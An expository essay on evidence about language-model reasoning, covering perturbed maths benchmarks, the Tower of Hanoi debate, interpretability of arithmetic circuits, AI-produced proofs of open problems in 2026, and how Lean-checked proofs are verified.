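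Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The comparison uses a single original version of each of the 100 problems, so chance alone can easily move a score of around 80% by several points. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of the significant cases. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python function instead of a worked answer. A model that does worse when the numbers change may have memorised the original problem, or it may just be worse at arithmetic with bigger numbers.

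Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested the effect of adding irrelevant details, which Długosz and colleagues did not. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Adding one irrelevant clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. These drops are too large to be due to chance, so the models' answers depended on information that should not matter. The test does not show why, but school problems seldom include a number for no reason, so a model may have learned to use every number it is given.

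This weakness has shrunk, though in *MathRobust-LV* (2025) every model still lost some accuracy on the GSM-Symbolic problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the same 100 original problems by increasing amounts. Only the accuracy of gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems contained distracting material. Rewording or reformatting the problems had little effect on the stronger models.

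### The Tower of Hanoi and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this and three other puzzles to test models that write a long chain of thought before answering. They could vary the size of each puzzle, and a simulator checked every move.

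Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more their accuracy fell to nearly zero. As they approached this point, they wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

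Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. At about ten tokens per move, listing the solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, but the models' output limits were 64,000 or 100,000. Some outputs gave the pattern and then stopped, with a note that the full list would be too long. The original paper also scored models as failing on puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can never all get across.

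In a revised version of their paper, Apple's researchers removed the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main result still held, because a nine-disk solution takes only about 5,000 tokens, and with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models attempting the Tower of Hanoi never reached their 30,000-token limit, so running out of tokens was not the main reason they failed.

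Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and it still struggled from about eight disks. But it reliably solved river-crossing puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which can take about 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty.

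### How errors build up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of its other moves, its chance of making n correct moves in a row is pⁿ.

| Disks | Moves | p = 99% | p = 99.9% | p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A player who knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but makes one mistake in every 10,000 moves, on average, would still fail the 15-disk puzzle 96% of the time. Accuracy can therefore collapse even when the player knows the method. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) overlooked this in interpreting their results in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine kinds of puzzle and again found sharp drops in accuracy as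 the puzzles got larger. They assumed that accuracy would fall gradually if the models reasoned and abruptly if they matched patterns. But they also gave the formula pⁿ for the chance of completing n moves without a mistake, where p is the chance of getting each move right. Under this formula, a steady error rate of 1% takes accuracy from 73% at five disks to 8% at eight.

The calculation does not explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not solve River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. With 99% accuracy per move, it would have succeeded about nine times in ten. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of this puzzle. Errors are also not independent, since *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models make more mistakes once the text contains their earlier ones.

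Raju and Netrapalli found that a formula like pⁿ fits real models badly. In theirs, small errors in attention build up together and cause a wrong token when their total crosses a threshold. If errors can go in two directions, the accuracy on a task of length c is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. Suppose a model is right half the time at a certain length. Independent errors would make it right 71% of the time at half that length and 25% at double. The formula of Raju and Netrapalli gives 94% and 16%, a much sharper fall.

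Raju and Netrapalli tested the general version of their formula, which relates accuracy to task length, on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disk labels so the models could not repeat a known solution, and put a simple algorithm in the prompt. Accuracy still fell with length, closely following the formula. Because the models had been given the algorithm, the decline came from carrying it out. The formula failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition but worked once the prompt required a particular algorithm. Raju and Netrapalli infer that the model otherwise switches methods as the numbers get longer, which is a different fault from noise. The formula has two adjustable numbers, and its good fit does not prove that noisy attention causes the decline.

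### Checking steps and writing programs

If a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next, a vote can remove most of them. Suppose a program asks for each move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote has a 99.99% chance of being correct and a move is accepted once it leads by two votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in 100 million. The chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks then rises from 4% to 99.97%.

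*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this method to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write a long chain of thought. Each request gave it the strategy, the last move and the current position, and asked for one move. The program accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong and their errors tended to coincide. Voting fails if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, and one step took 18 rounds to settle.

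This shows that reliable execution can be built from unreliable steps, but people supplied the strategy and divided the task into moves. *LEAD* (2026) also supplies the strategy, and asks models for each move and the resulting position. This distinguishes choosing the wrong move from updating the position incorrectly.

Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though from only a few trials. The program calls itself to move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then calls itself again to move the others on top of it. If this method works for n − 1 disks, it works for n, and since it works for one disk, it works for any number. This derivation covers puzzles of every size, whereas listing all 32,767 moves simulates only the 15-disk puzzle. Running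 the program also avoids the slips that a language model makes when it writes out the moves itself.

Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare the model to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and is testing understanding. The objection is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can copy the standard program without being able to invent it. It is weaker for a puzzle with new rules or an open mathematical problem, where there is no solution to copy.

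Shojaee and colleagues also doubt that a model can write complex programs if it cannot carry out steps reliably. But a programmer who would certainly make a mistake somewhere in 32,767 moves can still write a program that generates them and prove that it works.

### What researchers have found inside networks

Different methods can produce the same answers, so another way to identify a network's method is to examine its weights and internal activity. Neel Nanda and colleagues did this in 2023 with a small transformer trained to add modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised the answers to these, and much later began to get the other pairs right.

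The network had learned to add by rotation. On a clock face, nine hours after 5 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 270° plus 150° is 60° more than a full turn. The network represents each number by the sines and cosines of its angles on several such dials, and combines them using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

It then scores every answer c by adding up the cosines of the angles for a + b − c. The right answer has an angle of zero on every dial, so each cosine is 1, the maximum. With a single dial of 113 equal steps, an answer off by one would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network uses five dials that turn at different rates. If they all count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answers next to it score about −2.

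Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the network's calculation. The network failed when they removed the five dials, but did slightly better than before when they removed almost everything else. This is strong evidence that ordinary training can find an exact general method that nobody programmed. But the network had only one layer and could not take numbers above 112. In the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that small design changes can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for the same task.

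In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several language models answer short arithmetic problems without writing out steps. They found that the models relied on many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, rather than on a single algorithm, and called this a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, one neuron might respond because the result is between 150 and 180, and another because it ends in 8. Each neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern, and together they usually make 158 the most likely answer. Switching off the neurons for a pattern made the model worse at problems that matched it.

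Heuristics can also combine into a sound method. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum at 92, while another worked out that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Schools do not teach this method, but it always gives the right answer if the estimate is off by less than 5. The part of the network that handled 6 + 9 was also active in different kinds of text, for example when the model had to work out the year of a journal volume. This reuse is a modest form of the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked.

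When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model had probably learned the explanation from their writing, separately from learning to add. A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence of what it did. In a long calculation, however, written working can be part of how the model reaches its answer, because it has to read its earlier results back from the text. The researchers also reported that their tracing methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

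## The record of AI systems on open mathematical problems

Researchers cannot yet determine a large model's method from its weights, but they can examine what models have proved. These proofs did not come from controlled tests that varied one condition at a time. The companies chose the problems, ran models that outsiders could not use and published mainly their successes. But an open problem has no published solution to memorise, and a correct proof is correct regardless of what its publisher left out. The record can therefore show that a system is able to do something, but it is a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

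### Olympiad problems and First Proof

In July 2025 OpenAI tested an experimental language model on the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Three former medallists graded its written proofs, according to The Decoder. The model solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and a Google DeepMind model got the same score. OpenAI's team told Scientific American that they had trained the model by rewarding good attempts and had let it run for hours, whereas earlier models ran for minutes. The problems were new, but their setters already knew the answers and expected school pupils to find them within hours.

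Models still couldn't do research on their own. That September, Scott Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper but could help an expert who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025).

For First Proof, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians gave AI developers a week to solve ten questions from their own work that they had answered but not published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. In the mathematicians' own trials, public models had solved about two. An unreleased OpenAI model probably solved five. OpenAI had first counted six, but experts found a mistake in a solution it had been confident about. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that it is hard to establish whether solutions to such problems are correct without expert review. The results of the public and unreleased models are not directly comparable,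 because OpenAI's staff sometimes asked their model to refine or clarify an argument. They also passed text between it and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

### Points one unit apart

An AI system first resolved a famous open problem in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains. Erdős conjectured that for every ε above zero, the maximum number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, simplifies the model's proof and traces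 where its ideas came from.

Erdős had started from a grid of points with whole-number coordinates and used a distance longer than the spacing. Away from the edges, each point has 12 others at distance 5, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², with the signs and order free. Shrinking the grid by a factor of 5 turns all these distances into 1. Some distances work better than others:

| Distance | Neighbours of each point |
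|---|---|
| √5 | 8 |
| √65 = √(5 × 13) | 16 |
| √1,105 = √(5 × 13 × 17) | 32 |

Each extra prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But the grid has to be wider than the distance, so each extra prime also multiplies the number of points needed by about that prime. The next such primes are 29, 37 and 41, so each doubling multiplies the number of points by a larger factor than the last. The number of neighbours therefore grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

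The doubling comes from factorisation. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this system 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance 1 from zero. Every prime in Erdős's construction splits into a pair like this, and each way of choosing one factor from every pair produces a different point at distance 1.

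The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system instead. Adding further roots, such as √5 and √13, to the Gaussian integers gives larger systems called number fields. In suitable fields, a single ordinary prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors, and f can be as large as one likes. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations without new primes.

There are two drawbacks. First, a combination of factors need not correspond to an actual number in the field. The combinations fall into a limited number of classes, h, and comparing two from the same class does yield a number at distance 1 from zero. Some class contains at least 1/h of the combinations, so at least that many numbers are available. Second, the numbers in a larger field may be spread more thinly. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that there are infinite towers of fields in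 which both h and this thinning grow no faster than a fixed constant to the power f. The number of combinations can grow faster than that. The simplified proof, which builds on an idea of Will Sawin's, uses each pair k times, which gives k + 1 choices per pair instead of 2, and k can be as large as necessary.

It remains to get a finite set of points in the plane. Each number in such a field has f versions, much as a + b√2 has the twin a − b√2, and each version is a point in a plane. Take the numbers, with a fixed denominator allowed, whose versions all lie within some distance R of a chosen centre. The steps found above have length 1 in every version, so adding one to a number well inside this region does not take it out. Now plot only the first version of each number. The plot has at most C^f points, for some constant C, and the average point has at least c^f neighbours at distance 1, where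 c is a constant greater than 1. With n points, that is at least n^ε neighbours each, where

ε = ln c / ln C.

This is a fixed power, which Erdős thought impossible.

The simplified proof gives ε of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the formula guarantees an average of two neighbours per point only once n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. Sawin soon raised the lower bound to about n^1.014 pairs, as Aaronson recounts. The best upper bound is still n^(4/3).

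Most parts of the proof already existed. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument with classes, and other number theorists had built towers of fields in which chosen primes split. The model's new step was to let the field grow while the primes stayed fixed, in a problem about points in the plane. Sawin explained why an expert might have given up before trying this. In any fixed field, taking more points only gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that changing the field will help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size, and failed. He had thought of letting the size grow but called it "a very scary dynamic". The model produced its proof in one attempt, with no human help after it received the problem. People then worked with OpenAI's coding agent Codex to improve the writing.

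### Ten thousand agents on a fluid

People had a larger part in OpenAI's next famous result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with viscosity, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that it can. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that stretches into a thin strand as it shrinks and speeds up, while its energy stays finite. The official problem accepts an example with such a force, but the proof does not settle whether a flow can break down without one.

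OpenAI's researchers began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They gave every open Millennium problem to groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can run code, read stored web pages and send one another messages. They asked some groups to prove a version of the Navier–Stokes problem and others to disprove a version. The staff also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled an unforced version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the start. The Navier–Stokes work used 2.7 million messages and about 130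 billion tokens, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported a cost in the "millions of dollars".

Human mathematicians were also working on the same questions. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had seen that the force might be enough to make the equations break down. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took up this approach with the help of Anthropic's models, and on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations with a force can break down, as Scientific American reported. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had pursued Navier–Stokes after learning what the pair were doing. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair had proved the forced Euler result first and said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped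 improve its models.

The agents found the argument, but people chose the intermediate goal, decided when to concentrate on one problem and passed ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* described the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The case is strong evidence of what a directed team of agents can prove, but the unit distance result is better evidence of what a model does on its own.

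### The October release and VP ≠ VNP

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said the average computing effort was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, with complete Lean proofs for 42%.

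The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction. Leech and colleagues found that 14 more had needed repairs, which they considered normal for research mathematics.

The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is infeasible in general to improve even slightly on the standard approximations. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse*, her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her first impression that the text reads like the work of "someone who’s on psychedelics", full of references to earlier work with no explanation of their use. Aaronson had little doubt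 that the proof was right, since Lean had checked it, but he thought almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs.

In November two companies proved the same theorem on the same day. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, and the two differ only in the signs. The determinant is easy to compute because, with its signs, adding a multiple of one row to another leaves it unchanged. One can therefore turn every entry below the diagonal into zero in a few thousand operations, then multiply the entries on the diagonal. Nobody had found such a shortcut for the permanent, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is none. Under his conjecture, VP ≠ VNP,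 no fixed power of n bounds the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of every table with n rows.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two proofs. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as e^(c(log n)^(4/3)), for some constant c. OpenAI's proof, from later the same day, gives a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds eventually exceed every fixed power of n, but they are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method uses. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had included a lower bound of about n⁴/log n for the permanent. That bound applied only to formulas, which cannot reuse an intermediate result.

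### Memory, recombination and hints

Memorising answers cannot explain this record, because the literature contained no disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and most experts thought it was true. But the model could draw on the literature on number fields, and according to a blog post from the Mathematical Association of America, it used strategies that mathematicians had already explored. On that account, its contribution was to assume that Erdős was wrong and keep trying.

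Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, gave a similar explanation in the remarks by Alon and colleagues. To find the construction, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what nearly everyone believed, think other number fields worth the effort, and know enough about infinite towers. Few people met all these conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the experts behind the remarks would have found a counterexample in the time they spent studying the model's, if anyone had assembled them for the purpose, but nobody had a reason to. Arul Shankar took a more generous view after reading the model's chain of thought, which showed it quickly trying a wide range of ideas, then working methodically towards the proof once it reached the crucial one. He concluded that such models can have "original ingenious ideas".

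The charge of "mere recombination" is hard to test, since every proof recombines earlier mathematics to some degree. To make the charge more definite, Timothy Gowers proposed measuring how long a list of hints an expert would need to reconstruct the proof, with the hints coded in as few bits as possible. An expert without a k-bit hint could try all 2ᵏ possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, where t is the time the expert needs once the hint is known. For the unit distance problem, his hints were to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try fields of increasing size with primes of bounded size. He guessed that this list was fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem would have needed a much longer one.

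The formula also limits how much brute force can explain. Running 10,000 agents instead of one makes up for only about 13 bits of hint, because 2¹³ is 8,192. A system that finds proofs needing long hints has to be good at choosing what to try. But Gowers admitted that he was "speculating wildly", and nobody has measured the lengths of these hints. News can also be a hint, since OpenAI's agents started on the Millennium problems because of a rumour, and anyone still working on VP ≠ VNP after Anthropic's announcement knew which answer to aim for.

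When Gowers learned that the model had disproved the conjecture, he was relieved that it hadn't proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would have suggested a major new idea. He already expected AI to solve problems that would be hard to dismiss as easy in hindsight, and the October release partly confirmed this. By Leech and colleagues' count, only 21% of its results were counterexamples. Aaronson reports that Moshkovitz, who knew the earlier attempts well, said the Unique Games proof introduces a completely new construction. Her assessment is the best evidence in the record against the view that AI merely recombines known ideas, although she formed it within a day or so of seeing a very obscure text.

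Another October paper proved a large part of what the Riemann hypothesis says about where the zeros of the zeta function lie. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Number theorists had not expected anyone to prove so strong a partial result without proving the whole hypothesis, so combining known methods can evidently be very hard. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, joked that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, unlike most mathematicians, who have new ideas and write well.

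### Failed attempts and the choice of problems

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, which means it published results on about 9% of them, or about 6% counting only full solutions. An earlier announcement gave a rate of 45%, but for a different set of problems. None of these rates predicts how a model would do on a particular problem that a mathematician cares about.

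Failures also add to the time and money spent per solution. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, it used about 51 hours for every full solution. OpenAI said that each of August's ten results cost under $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it didn't say how many unsolved problems had cost as much. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. In September, more than half of the 300 billion tokens went on problems other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can seldom judge how much help a prompt gave.

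Wood was more worried about false proofs, because the published record omits cases where a model's claimed proof was wrong. She thought it would often be easier for AI to convince people it had a proof than to find a correct one. For a mathematician who has to check the output, a model that produces one sound proof in three attempts is much more useful than one that produces one in 300, but a list of successes looks the same for both.

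None of this makes the published proofs less correct, and unpublished failures can quickly go out of date. For example, OpenAI tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in September, and Anthropic had a proof two months later.

### Posing problems and building theories

People posed all the famous problems in this record. Erdős asked about unit distances, Valiant defined VP and VNP, and Subhash Khot formulated the Unique Games Conjecture. Daniel Litt observed in May that the best autonomous AI mathematics came from working through whole lists of problems, while a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. He added that many in his own field work on long programmes more than on single problems, and that well-known open problems there are seldom solved by a clever argument without new theory. Bloom found little new theory in the unit distance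 proof. The proof showed that number theory is more useful to discrete geometry than people had suspected, but it introduced no powerful geometric tools.

The October papers come closer to building theory. One proves that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. The usual plan for extending the result to fractions was to use a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody had found one. The model's proof avoids that step and relies on two other new theorems from the same release. Four more October papers cite the result on the zeta function. The models were therefore proving general results that other arguments could use, as people do when they develop a theory. However,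 nobody has shown that the models introduced a concept that mathematicians will adopt.

Machines can pose mathematical problems. In the 1980s Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that generated conjectures about networks of points and links, and mathematicians published proofs of some of them. In 1988 Fan Chung proved Graffiti's conjecture that in any connected network, the average number of links on the shortest path between two points is at most the number of points in the largest set with no direct links among them. Posing questions worth years of work is difficult, and the 2026 record contains almost no evidence of whether AI systems can do it, because the companies asked their systems for solutions. A proof is easy to reward in training and to announce because it is right or wrong, whereas the value of a definition or a question emerges over years of use. Gowers guessed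 that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions, and nothing in the record gives a reason why it could not.

AI systems have also left some well-known problems open, including whether the rank of an elliptic curve can be arbitrarily large. The elliptic curve y² = x³ − 2, for example, has the solution x = 3, y = 5. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at another solution in fractions, with x = 129/100, and drawing more lines through the solutions produces infinitely many. All the curve's solutions in fractions come from the first, so it has rank 1. A curve that needs two independent starting solutions has rank 2, and so on. Noam Elkies set a record in 2006 with a curve of rank at least 28, and in 2024 he and Zev Klagsbrun raised it to at least 29. Another record curve would not settle the question, because that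 takes an argument about infinitely many curves.

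## What a machine-checked proof shows and leaves out

Mathematicians could read and rewrite the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, but nobody has yet done this for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a four-page note saying he believed he had found a proof with Claude (quoted by Maddmaths! in *L'AI ha dimostrato l'Ipotesi di Riemann?*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge had also tried to produce a readable version, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, so mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't know why.

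The hypothesis is about the zeta function. For a complex number s with real part above 1, this is the sum

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and there is a standard way to extend it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a smooth formula.

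### Matching the statement

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard explained how to judge a claim that someone has checked a theorem in Lean. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he posed four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, which depends on whether the checker is sound?

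Buzzard gives an example of a faulty formal statement, a few lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles because stating a theorem in Lean does not require proving it.

A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because nobody can give a valid proof of a false statement. If someone tried to exclude zero by requiring a > 0 but typed a < 0, no natural number would meet the condition, so Lean would accept a one-line proof.

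The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check. It is one line in Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because functions in Lean need a value for every input, even where the mathematical function has none.

Some statements depend on far more code. Buzzard reports that a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and he considered the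 proof itself the best evidence that the statement was right. But the proof is evidence only that the definitions don't leave a group off the list, since the theorem would then be false and Axiom could not have proved it. With an extra group on the list, the theorem would be weaker than the real one but still provable.

The Lean code that comes with a paper can also state a lesser theorem than the paper does. About 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, and Buzzard reports that in around 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard had no reason to think that the other files would fail his tests, but many of them had not been tested yet.

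Even a faithful statement may not be the question people cared about. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett says OpenAI's proof, which relies on an outside force, is eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole".

### Compiling the code and comparing the theorems

When Lean compiles a proof, it fills in the details and checks every step. Compiling a proof millions of lines long takes a powerful computer. Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on his own machine and soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

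*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs the checks Sutherland ran on the day of Alpöge's release. All 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors. By the next day, dozens of people had reported the same result.

Lean code can compile even when the proof is incomplete. Lean accepts the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, though it gives a warning. An author can also declare the theorem to be an axiom instead of proving it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells authors to check that the build includes the file with the main theorem and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Sutherland found that Alpöge's proof uses just three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another is the axiom of choice from set theory, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal.

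Code can also give a familiar name to something else, so that a theorem called the Riemann hypothesis is about another function. To rule this out, Lean users wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Sutherland also found that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. His checks covered four other theorems in the release, one of which extends the hypothesis to all Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

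### Bugs in the checker

All these checks rely on Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that verifies each step. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

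Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traces the error to the kernel's handling of nested definitions, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel left part of such a definition unchecked. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after someone reported the bug.

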